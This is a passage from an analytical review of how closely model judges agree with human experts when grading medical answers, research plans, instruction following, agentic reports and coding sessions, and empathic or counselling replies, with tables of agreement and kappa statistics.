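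Giving the judge a better source can resolve some disagreements about facts, but no guideline passage will establish whether an answer sounds alarmist. For communication, the nearest equivalent would be a narrower definition or a set of answers already scored by experts, and both depend on experts agreeing about what they want.

### Items with a reference answer

A model judge can agree very closely with people when it has a reliable reference for every item. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu et al., 2026) presents PhysAssistBench, a benchmark for models that help physicians. In each of a session's four turns, a physician makes a request, and the model can search a patient's hospital record or question a simulated patient. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, then marks the reply against several rubric items, using the correct information from the record.

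To test the judge, Du and colleagues had eight trained annotators mark the same 3,864 items on replies from one model, GLM-5. Half of the items came from English sessions and half from Chinese. The judge and the annotators gave the same mark on 95.4% of the items.

| Kind of item | Items | Agreement, English | Agreement, Chinese | Agreement, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 1,848 | 96.5% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
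| Clinical interpretation | 1,434 | 96.0% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Use of earlier context | 248 | 93.5% | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| Hallucination and safety | 334 | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.8% |

The differences are small in percentage points, but the judge and the annotators disagreed on 7.7% of the context items, about twice the 3.8% for factual accuracy. The gap appears in both languages, though it may partly be chance because there were only 19 disagreements on context. Agreement on clinical interpretation was only slightly lower than on factual accuracy, even though interpretation might seem much more open to dispute.

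The type of request made little difference either. Agreement was 95.7% for turns that required clinical reasoning and 95.3% for turns that only asked the model to look something up.

These high percentages are not just a result of most items getting the same mark. GLM-5's average rubric score on the whole benchmark was about 70%. If the judge and the annotators both marked about 70% of the sampled items as met, they would agree by chance 58% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.89. Chance agreement may be higher in some categories. If GLM-5 passed nearly all the safety items, for example, 96% agreement on them would be less impressive.

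Agreement was probably high mainly because graders only had to recognise a clinical judgement that someone had already made. The annotators had checked that each item corresponded to the reference answer for its turn, so for an item on clinical interpretation, a grader checks whether the reply contains the interpretation in the reference. In Jha and colleagues' study, graders gave an overall score for correctness, which left much more to each grader's judgement.

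The annotators were also not physicians, so the 95.4% does not measure agreement with clinicians. They had research experience in clinical AI and language processing, and a single physician reviewed the sessions for realism. Du and colleagues report no human baseline for this test. The study supports only the conclusion that a judge with a good reference can mark facts and clinical interpretations about equally well. None of its four categories is about style, so it does not show whether the same judge would do as well on tone.

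### Rare-disease case reports

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with clinicians in *MedCaseAgent*. Their system turns a patient's notes and images into a draft case report, an article in which physicians describe an unusual patient. Five clinicians each reviewed reports on six of ten hospital cases, so every case had three reviews. Chu and colleagues paired each of the 30 reviews with a model judge's assessment of the same report under the same rubric, and counted scores up to two points apart on the 10-point scales as agreement.

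| Dimension | Pairs in agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 23 of 30 | 0.74 |
| Clinical coherence | 24 of 30 | 0.76 |
| Omission | 26 of 30 | 0.69 |
| Citation accuracy | 24 of 30 | 0.73 |
| Hallucination (pass or fail) | 30 of 30 | Undefined |

Omission has the most pairs in agreement and factuality has the fewest, yet omission has the lowest kappa. Both orderings can be correct because kappa, unlike the counts, corrects for chance agreement. If the reports differed less in what they left out than in their factual accuracy, the omission scores could be closer together and still produce a lower kappa.

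Neither ordering deserves much weight, because the highest and lowest counts differ by only three pairs. The 30 pairs also come from only ten cases, so they are not independent. If a judge misread one report, the same mistake could affect three pairs. Chu and colleagues present the coefficients as descriptive and do not adjust them for this dependence.

The judge and the clinicians agreed perfectly on hallucination, with both passing the report in all 30 pairs. Because neither found any invented content, we can't tell whether the judge would notice invented content that a clinician had spotted. Kappa is undefined because neither side ever failed a report.

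This check also lacks a measure of agreement among clinicians to compare the judge against. Chu and colleagues could have calculated one, since three clinicians reviewed every case, but they report only agreement with the judge. The check also doesn't cover communication in the usual sense. On their main benchmark, a group of four model judges scores readability and four other qualities, but readability is not among the dimensions they compared with clinicians. The closest one is clinical coherence, which depends on medical content as much as on writing.

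A separate test hints that judges and clinicians may read the writing differently. Chu and colleagues showed 32 clinicians five pairs of reports each, one generated and one published, and asked which was generated. Twenty-six clinicians were right on at most three pairs, almost exactly the number expected from random guessing. Four model judges, given the same kind of task, identified the generated report 63.9% of the time on average. If every clinician had been that accurate, we would expect only about 19 of them to get three or fewer right. The judges apparently noticed something that most clinicians missed or did not associate with machine writing. It may have been style, but it could also have been the content or the citations.

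### Physician groups at a larger scale

The study by Zheng and colleagues has far more data than any of these. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and a more senior one of 45, and three model judges all marked the same 82,500 items. The main results break down agreement by the model that wrote the answers and by case, but not by kind of item.

Across the full benchmark, answers met 60.2% of the generic items, which cover communication, disclaimers and safety rules, and 38.8% of the items about the clinical content of a particular case. The gap appears for all 11 models. It shows where the answers are weak, but not whether graders agree more on one group of items than on the other.

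Overall, GPT-5.1 came close to the human level in macro F1, but it was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of items as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Together with the macro F1 scores, these rates imply that in about five of every six disagreements, the physicians had marked the item as met and GPT-5.1 had not.

If GPT-5.1 is equally strict on every kind of item, its agreement with physicians should be lower on all of them. If it is strict mainly when an answer implies something without stating it, agreement should fall most on detailed clinical items. Zheng and colleagues' observations about the physicians make the second possibility worth testing. The two groups agreed least on answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each, macro F1 between the groups was below 0.6 in about 28% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for the three models with the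 highest agreement.

The low-agreement cases often involved plausible answers that implied an emergency threshold, a medication limit or a follow-up plan without stating it. Physicians may agree on the medical content but differ over how explicitly an answer must state such details, as in HealthBench's emergency conversations.

Breaking down the 82,500 marks by generic and case-specific items would help a great deal, because it would provide a human baseline from two separate groups, enough items for precise estimates, and the same wording for physicians and judges. The generic items would still need sorting, because they mix communication with safety and disclaimers.

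### One figure for several dimensions

Some clinical evaluations combine the scores for each dimension before measuring agreement. In *MedHELM*, a broad evaluation of language models on medical tasks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report that a panel of model judges agreed with clinicians slightly more overall (0.47) than clinicians agreed with one another (0.43).

A combined figure can hide a shortfall on one dimension. Suppose clinicians agree with one another at 0.60 on accuracy and 0.26 on clarity, an average of 0.43. A judge that agrees with them at 0.74 on accuracy and 0.20 on clarity averages 0.47, which is above the clinicians' average even though the judge falls below their level on clarity. Another judge could also average 0.47 with 0.55 on accuracy and 0.39 on clarity, falling short on accuracy instead. The second judge would be the better choice for assessing how clearly a chatbot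 explains things to patients, but someone who saw only the averages couldn't tell the two apart.

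## Does the difference hold in research, writing and instruction following?

Outside medicine, there is little evidence that model judges match people better on facts than on style. In one study of research plans, after correction for chance, agreement is no higher on whether a plan meets its requirements than on whether it is clear, although raw agreement is much higher on requirements. In a large test of instruction following, judges mark tone about as accurately as content, but the researchers chose and labelled the items in a way that removed much of the disagreement that could have revealed a difference. How easily a grader can check an item against the text may predict agreement better than whether the item is about facts or style.

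### Research plans

For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 25 machine-learning experts compared pairs of research plans for 100 goals taken from published papers. A model wrote both plans in each pair, one before its training and one after. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each assessment. They chose the better plan on each of five criteria and gave both plans an overall score out of ten. Three model judges made the same comparisons.

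The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of the experts, with kappa in brackets. The second column shows how often the experts preferred the trained model's plan.

| Criterion | Experts preferring the trained model's plan | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 77.1% | 83.6% (0.33) | 83.8% (0.26) | 78.0% (−0.09) |
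| Soundness | 72.5% | 80.5% (0.32) | 77.3% (0.03) | 69.6% (0.05) |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% | 78.6% (0.41) | 75.6% (0.01) | 55.4% (−0.05) |
| Feasibility | 36.4% | 70.9% (0.23) | 62.8% (0.16) | 73.3% (0.20) |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% | 65.8% (0.33) | 50.0% (0.09) | 64.1% (0.22) |

The researchers conclude that agreement is generally higher on objective criteria, such as addressing requirements, than on subjective ones, such as clear execution. The agreement percentages fit that conclusion, but the kappas mostly do not. GPT-5-Thinking has the same kappa on both criteria, Claude-4-Sonnet has a higher kappa on clear execution, and only Gemini-2.5-Pro has a higher kappa on addressing requirements. GPT-5-Thinking's highest kappa is for predicting which plan would lead to better research, arguably the most speculative of the five questions.

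The percentages and kappas differ because the experts had a strong favourite on requirements but not on clarity. A judge that always picked the trained model's plan, without reading either, would agree with the experts often on requirements and less than half the time on clarity. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the published figures, is 76–80% on requirements and 45–54% on clarity, depending on the judge. Chance would therefore produce a gap of about 26 to 33 percentage points between the two criteria, and the actual gaps are 14 to 34 points.

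We also can't conclude that judges are better on clarity. The kappas for overall preference have margins of error of about ±0.2, and the kappas for single criteria are probably just as imprecise because they come from the same 100 pairs.

The two criteria are also a poor match for facts and style. "Addresses requirements" includes whether the plan's hypotheses are important, which is a matter of judgement. "Clear to execute" is partly about content. For example, the experts' instructions describe a plan as unclear because it proposes to use a "world model" without saying how to obtain one.

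The experts probably did not agree much among themselves. All three preferred the same plan overall for only 33 of the 100 goals. On average, they picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and three experts choosing independently at random at that rate would be unanimous on about 37 goals. Tied scores may have lowered the observed count. The verdicts can't have been entirely random, because GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.44. Still, human agreement on comparing research plans looks low, so a judge with a low kappa is not necessarily a poor one.

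### Strict judges and lenient experts

After comparing the plans, the experts marked each plan against ten rubric items written for that goal. The judges were far stricter than the experts. They agreed with the expert majority 89–98% of the time when it marked an item as not met, but only 22–49% of the time when it marked an item as met.

These rates imply that the experts' majority vote marked about 84% of items as met for the trained model's plans. GPT-5-Thinking marked about 25% as met, Claude-4-Sonnet 29% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 40%. In at least 95% of the disagreements, the experts passed the item and the judge failed it. The judges' high agreement on failed items is therefore less informative than it seems, because a judge that failed three quarters of all items at random would still agree with three quarters of the experts' fails.

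Much of this disagreement seems to be about how good a plan has to be to pass. Under the study's rules, a plan met an item only if the relevant part passed seven checks. It had to cover what the item asked for, give specific details, justify its choices, contain no overlooked flaws, use effort and money efficiently, raise no ethical concerns and fit with the rest of the plan. The experts were told to be strict, but they usually passed an item if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The judges applied the checks much more literally.

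A single rubric item can contain both a question with a plain answer and several that call for judgement. For example, one item in the study requires a method to be fully automated. An expert and a model judge can agree that the plan describes an automated method but disagree about whether it gives enough detail or a good enough reason for each step.

The judges' agreement with one another on the separate checks fits this explanation. Their kappas were 0.57 to 0.63 on whether the plan covered what the item required, but no higher than about 0.35 on whether it justified its choices or overlooked a flaw. These figures compare models only with other models, so experts might not show the same pattern. Still, the results suggest that it would help to ask graders separately whether the plan includes something and whether it does it well enough.

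### Tone and content in instruction following

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,486 items. For each item, a judge decides whether a response did one thing that its instruction required. Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to sort the items into 13 types, which they grouped under content, form, quality and style. They measured how often four judges marked the items correctly.

| Items | Example | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
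|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All content | | 76.9% | 86.1% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| All style | | 79.2% | 86.6% | 74.7% | 78.5% |
| Including content | A travel plan gives the length of each stay | 77.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Tone | A script stays friendly and engaging | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Role and persona | The reply fits a very shy 11-year-old girl | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
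| Format | The text has the form of a video script | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Order | A list runs from oldest to newest | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |

Three of the four judges were slightly more accurate on style than on content, while o3-mini was slightly more accurate on content. None of these differences is larger than 2.5 points.

The differences within each group are larger. Tone was GPT-4o's best type of the 13 and order was its worst, even though anyone can check the order of a list. For o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, order was the best type. All the judges marked the same items, so the items themselves can't explain the reversal. The likely reason is that checking an order takes several small steps, which some models carry out more reliably than others.

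Role and persona items were harder than average for every judge except GPT-4o. They also seem more open to interpretation than most tone items. Two people may agree that a script sounds friendly but have different ideas of how a very shy 11-year-old would write.

Pan and colleagues also describe format as difficult for all four judges, but they compare it with other items about form, which o3-mini in particular handles well. On format, o3-mini was 84.9% accurate, compared with 81.4% on the benchmark as a whole.

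The groups only roughly match the difference between facts and style. Content items are usually about whether something is present, not whether it is true. The style group includes items on whether every sentence is in the future tense and whether the response takes account of earlier messages. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between tone and including content. GPT-4o was nearly 7 points more accurate on tone than on including content, while each of the other three judges had a gap of no more than about 2 points between the two.

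### How the correct marks were chosen

In this benchmark, models supplied the correct marks, and people checked only a sample. Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 items from existing benchmarks, all written or checked by people, and reduced them in three steps:

1. Four models marked all the items for each response in one pass. Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which the four agreed.
2. The same models marked the remaining items one at a time and gave reasons. The 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy set.
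3. For the rest, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read those reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which these two agreed became the hard set, and Pan and colleagues discarded the others.

Only about 17% of the original items remained, and a judge's accuracy on them partly measures its agreement with other models. On the hard set, o3 had the highest balanced accuracy of the 12 judges tested, at 84.8%. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on met items and its accuracy on unmet items, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%. o3's lead is unsurprising, since an item could enter the hard set only if o3 agreed with its label. Its score was still lower than this would suggest, because o3 often contradicted verdicts it had helped to set when it marked the items without seeing the other models' reasons.

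Two people separately marked the items in a sample of 160 labels, then settled their differences through discussion. Their final marks agreed with 85% of the labels (kappa 0.70), which is good agreement for items on which four strong models had initially disagreed. But a judge that matched these two people perfectly would score about 85%, slightly below gpt-oss-120b's 86.2%. If label errors are more common for some types of item than for others, they could easily create or hide a gap of two or three points.

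Choosing items this way also tends to reduce differences between types. Suppose the four models disagree on 10 of 100 content items and 30 of 100 tone items. Only those 40 items remain after the first step, so every remaining item caused disagreement, although tone items were originally three times as likely to do so. If o3 and DeepSeek-R1 then disagree on the ten hardest tone items, those are discarded too. A judge could then score 80% on both types, and the original difference would be visible only in the number of items discarded.

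The most informative items about style are therefore the most likely to be missing. In the co-scientist study, the researchers kept the cases on which graders disagreed, but raw agreement made the gap between criteria look larger than it was. Pan and colleagues removed many of the cases on which graders were most likely to disagree, which probably made any gap look smaller. The two results differ partly for these reasons, and neither gives a clean comparison of facts and style.

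### Scores for writing

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores a draft against a rubric the writer can define, explains the scores and suggests changes. The paper reports that the tool's scores align well with experts' judgements, based on a set of expert-annotated texts and a further test with two experts.

A close match on total scores could hide disagreement about style, as with the combined figures in some clinical evaluations. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a draft gets level 2 out of 5 for creativity, which counts for 20% of the total, and level 3 on the other three criteria, including clarity and engagement, for a total of 56 out of 100. An expert who rated creativity one level higher and a criterion worth 25% one level lower would give a total of 55, despite disagreeing with the judge on half of the criteria.

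### Long reports and coding sessions

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) allows a firmer test because it uses labels from people. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 items on research reports and 843 on coding sessions. AI systems that search for and combine sources wrote the reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The coding sessions are full records of a model's work on a programming task, including its messages, commands and their results, and average about 49,400 tokens.

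Hired annotators and a second group from the research team marked every item separately. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers then settled the remaining cases. Agreement was much higher than in most of the medical studies, and careful preparation probably helped. Peng and colleagues tested several annotation teams, chose the most accurate one and trained it on cases that had caused mistakes. Under the written rules, annotators had to accept paraphrases, be strict about numbers and formats, and never add a requirement the item did not state.

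The next table shows balanced accuracy on the research reports. The last column is the average for 17 of the 18 judges, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which did little better than guessing.

| Category | What the items cover | Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 | Average of 17 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Structure, presentation, required placement | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.8 |
| Numbers | Dates, counts, limits | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.4 |
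| Facts | Claims, evidence, coverage | 93.8 | 91.0 | 88.8 |
| Logic | Reasoning, causes, conditions | 95.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

All 17 judges were more accurate on format than on facts, the reverse of what we would expect if facts were always easier for judges. But format here does not include tone or empathy, and a judge might check it by looking for a table with certain columns. Checking a factual item might require deciding whether a claim in the middle of a long report means the same as the claim in the rubric, or whether the report leaves out an important part of it.

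The best judge's balanced accuracy was about the same as the average for the two human groups, 94.7 against 94.5 on the reports and 89.4 against 90.5 on the coding sessions. The comparison favours the human graders, because the final labels came from their own marks. It also combines all categories, so we can't use it to calculate a judge's shortfall on facts or format alone.

Like Pan and colleagues, Peng and colleagues left out some of the items that matter most for this question. They removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and their rules also excluded items that depend on subjective preference. This is sensible for producing reliable labels, but it means RuVerBench can't show how judges handle matters of taste.

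On the coding sessions, the same 17 judges averaged 81.5 on whether the model had done the task, 81.0 on planning, 78.6 on following rules and 77.1 on using tools. Tool use can be hard to verify, even though the record shows every command and its result, because the relevant commands may be far apart in a very long record, with failed attempts and repairs in between. Marking four or five items in a single call lowered every tested judge's score on the coding sessions, often by more than ten points, but had a small and mixed effect on the reports.

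### Why judges get checkable items wrong

Peng and colleagues describe two common kinds of mistake in the standard a judge applies. Sometimes a judge accepts partial evidence. One item required a table row to give a study's title, a particular statistical test and information on industry diversification, but the judge passed a row that had none of these because it included the market, the period and the main conclusion. In other cases, a judge adds a requirement of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described GitHub's filters for copied code because it had not explicitly called them a necessary safeguard.

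A judge can also replace a rubric item with a general rule. One item required a coding assistant to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a session in which the assistant wrote in English, because English matched the user's message. The two languages are easy to tell apart, so the error came from applying a reasonable rule instead of the one in the rubric.

Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions. Peng and colleagues conclude that mistakes depend more on the judge than on the item's difficulty. That is probably right, but difficulty still matters. If two judges each made independent mistakes on 8% of the items, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the items that at least one got wrong. The overlap on the reports is several times higher, so some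 items must be harder for all three.

On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues told the judges to pass an item only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely. On the coding sessions, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The instruction may correct a lenient judge but make an already strict one too strict.

Some errors also persist when a judge marks the same item repeatedly, even if the item has a verifiable answer. GPT-OSS-120B marked each coding item in the subset nine times and was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of them. The majority vote was therefore wrong on those items, and the judge's overall score was 3.6 points lower than with a single vote.

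### Is checkability a better predictor?

A rubric item is easy to check if it is clear what would satisfy it and the evidence is easy to find. Many factual items meet both conditions, which may be why agreement often looks higher on facts. But not all factual items do, and some stylistic items also meet both.

| Item | Is it clear what counts? | Is the evidence easy to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the aspirin dose as 300 mg | Yes | Yes |
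| Every sentence is in the future tense | Yes | Yes, by reading each sentence |
| Every tool command uses the right settings | Yes | No, if the record is very long |
| The plan justifies its choices well | No | Usually |
| The reply fits a very shy 11-year-old | No | Yes |

How clear the standard was, or how easily graders could find the evidence, could explain several results that the difference between facts and style cannot. Judges did better on the format of research reports than on their facts, and they had trouble grading tool use in long coding sessions. In the clinical benchmark by Du and colleagues, judges and annotators agreed nearly as well on clinical interpretation as on factual accuracy, because the correct interpretation was already written down.

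Predicting agreement requires considering the judge as well as the item, because checkability does not explain every result. GPT-4o did poorly on the order of lists, which is easy to verify, and very well on tone, which is less clear-cut. Its result on tone may be partly because contested items were removed, or because models agree on what sounds friendly.

The reasoning would also be circular if we called an item easy to check because graders agreed on it, then used checkability to explain their agreement. In a fair test, one group would rate how easy each item is to check before anyone grades with it. Experts and model judges would then grade the same answers separately, and the researchers would keep every item, including those on which the experts disagreed. If checkability predicts agreement better than the distinction between fact and style does, a precisely defined tone item should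 produce more agreement than a vague factual one.

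## How well do experts and model judges agree on empathy?

Experts can agree on empathy about as well as on medical facts, and the better model judges come close to the human level. Agreement is highest on acts that graders can point to in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice, and less predictable on whether a reply shows understanding. Most worryingly, model judges often miss dismissive or harmful wording that experts notice. Few studies asked the people seeking support what they thought of the replies.

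### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations come from four datasets, each with its own rating scale and its own questions (21 in all). The three experts, all co-authors, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main model judge.

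The table shows quadratic weighted kappa for 13 of the questions. The expert column gives the median kappa of the three expert pairs. The other columns compare the judge's and the crowdworkers' ratings with the median expert rating.

| What the graders rated | Experts with one another | Judge with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice or help | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
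| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Shows empathy (one overall question) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
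| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Is fluent and easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Across all 21 questions, the judge's median kappa was 0.60, and the experts' was 0.58. The judge's kappa was higher than the experts' on ten questions, lower on ten and the same on one. With only 50 conversations per question, each kappa has a margin of error of very roughly ±0.2.

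Kumar and colleagues call this near-expert reliability. That seems fair, although the comparison favours the judge because the experts' median is more stable than one person's rating. A fourth expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.58, and whose errors were independent of theirs, would agree with the median at about 0.65. The judge also received a long guide to empathic replies and three example conversations with expert scores, while the experts had only a brief overview and the questions.

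The median expert rating is a steadier target, which also explains why the judge appears to do twice as well as the experts on communicating an understanding. Two experts agreed at 0.62 on this question, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. When two of three ratings match, the median equals that rating, so the judge could agree closely with the median by interpreting the question as those two experts did.

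On dismissing emotions, though, the judge fell far short of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with kappas of at most 0.14. The experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations, so the rarity of dismissive replies, which can lower kappa, does not by itself explain the models' low scores.

Crowdworkers had a median kappa of 0.33 with the experts and gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding. Up to an hour of training didn't close the gap for the crowdworkers who rated whether replies explored the person's feelings. Their kappa with the experts was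 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the experts.

### Visible acts and overall impressions

Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed more when a question concerned clear wording or behaviour. A grader can point to a question the supporter asked or advice they gave, but has to guess at the supporter's intentions or the other person's feelings. The top of the table fits this explanation well.

Further down, the pattern is less clear. The experts agreed at 0.65 on whether a reply would make someone feel validated, which is an impression, but at only 0.39 on whether a supporter validated someone's emotions, which sounds more like an act. The first question was about two-turn exchanges, and the second was about live chats with a median of 13 turns. In a long chat, a supporter may validate a feeling early and dismiss it later, and graders can weigh the two moments differently.

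The experts' agreement on impressions may also reflect one general opinion of the reply. For the two-turn exchanges, they answered nine questions, including whether the reply would make the person feel understood, accepted, seen and cared for. For eight of the nine, the experts' other ratings accounted for more than 90% of the variation in their answers. A rubric that lists these as separate items would count much the same judgement several times.

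When an act is clear, agreement can be almost perfect. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to patients' demands in simulated emergency care. Two physicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.936 on whether the model had given in, and a panel of three model judges agreed with the individual physicians at 0.957 and 0.936. The physicians also labelled 5.3% and 10.5% of the 95 conversations as a subtler outcome, avoidance, but the panel never used that label.

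Training graders on a shared definition may help with the less obvious acts. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students trained on a common coding scheme rated four components of empathy. Their agreement with the model, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.749 for interpretation, 0.732 for exploration, 0.658 for reflection and 0.601 for emotional reactions. Like weighted kappa, ICC takes account of how far apart ratings are. The students also agreed least with one another on reflection and emotional reactions. The model and the students agreed most on interpretation, which had divided Kumar and colleagues' experts. Those experts had no shared coding scheme, but the two studies also used different material.

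Part of the disagreement may come from forcing graders to choose one reply over another. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) uses a model judge to decide which of two medical replies is more empathetic. Adding the option "equally empathetic" made the judge's verdicts more consistent with human ratings.

### Empathy, facts and unsafe advice in counselling

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 mental-health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist on the forum and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source. Nine language models then rated the same answers on the same criteria.

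The experts agreed slightly more on empathy than on facts. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was 0.83 for empathy, 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.72 for toxicity, which covers harmful, stigmatising or dismissive language. Each value is an average over questions with only four answers, so small differences between the values mean little. The experts' standards also varied with experience. On 64 answers marked by raters from every experience group, those with one to three years of experience gave an average empathy score of 3.58, while those with more than ten years gave 2.97.

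Li and colleagues compare the judges' average scores with the experts', which shows whether the judges scored higher or lower overall but not how closely they matched the experts on individual answers. The next table averages the published scores over the four sources of answers.

| Criterion | Experts | Average of nine judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Factual consistency (1 to 4) | 3.42 | 3.95 | 3.80 |
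| Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.84 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Answers with medical advice that only a professional should give | 12% | 2% | 2% |

On average, the judges graded too generously on every criterion. They overrated empathy by about a point, and they gave almost perfect scores for facts and toxicity, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones. GPT-5 came close to the experts' average on empathy but was hardly better than the other judges at detecting toxicity.

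The judges scored empathy generously, but six of the nine ranked the four sources in the same order as the experts. The experts rated Llama 3.3 highest and GPT-4 second, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the therapists almost tied behind them. Two other judges differed only by swapping Gemini 1.5 Pro and the therapists, and the ninth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked its own answers second. A judge that matches the experts' order could be useful for comparing the average empathy of several chatbots, even if its scores are too high to use with a pass mark.

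Li and colleagues also asked the judges to copy out any toxic sentences. Of the 111 sentences that at least two experts had flagged as toxic, seven judges found none, GPT-5 found one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo found three. The best judge on medical advice found 17 of 61 such sentences, and the best on factual errors found 46 of 102, all of them in the therapists' answers. At least two of five raters had flagged each of these sentences, so the average expert must have flagged at least 40% of them.

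That reference point favors the experts, who often flagged different sentences. A second expert flagged only about one in seven of the sentences flagged for medical advice. Still, the judges missed nearly all of the toxic wording that experts agreed on.

### Judges that are too strict

A second test in *CounselBench* produced errors in the other direction. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific failures, and nine models answered them. Experts decided whether each answer showed the failure its question was meant to provoke. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers after being given a description of the failure and an example. The table shows the average share of answers marked as failures.

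| Failure | Experts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a specific medication | 7% | 49% |
| Suggests a specific therapy technique | 43% | 47% |
| Speculates about medical symptoms | 39% | 73% |
| Is judgemental | 13% | 12% |
| Is apathetic | 26% | 28% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 31% | 49% |

GPT-4.1 flagged the two failures of tone about as often as the experts did, but it flagged medication advice more than six times as often. The two columns don't cover exactly the same answers, because GPT-4.1's figures average three sets of responses. Even where the rates are similar, the judge and the experts may have objected to different answers.

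Eight judges agreed poorly with the experts on individual answers, matching them on 63% to 74% across all six failures. The experts found a failure in only about 26% of answers, so a judge that never flagged a failure would also have matched them about 74% of the time. Only one expert labelled each answer, so agreement between experts can't be measured for comparison.

The wording of the task probably explains much of the reversal. When a judge has to search an answer for anything harmful, it may miss a sentence that a counsellor would flag. When the prompt names a failure and gives an example, the judge may accept a loose match. For instance, it might count a general mention of antidepressants as a medication suggestion, while a clinician would look for a recommendation to this user.

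Many of the judges in *CounselBench* are now old, but newer work has mixed results. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three frontier models with a psychologist and found none of them reliable for grading the safety of mental-health conversations. By contrast, in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models scored patient-facing health assistants within one point of clinicians in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the dimension, while clinicians were within one point of each other in 63% to 93%. The jury mostly gave lower scores than the clinicians did.

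### Empathy in answers to patients

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* allows a more direct comparison of empathy and accuracy. A senior ophthalmologist, a resident and a model judge all rated a sample of 640 answers to patients' questions about their eyes. The paper compares the judge with each doctor separately, so the judge's agreement isn't raised by the lower noise of a combined rating.

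| Kappa | Accuracy | Empathy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologist and resident | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.572 |
| Judge and ophthalmologist | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.436 |
| Judge and resident | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.471 |

The doctors agreed with each other about as much on empathy as on accuracy, and on both, the model judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. The judge's agreement with the doctors was lower than their agreement with each other only on completeness, which many rubrics treat as a matter of content. To grade completeness, a grader has to know what the answer left out and whether the patient needed it.

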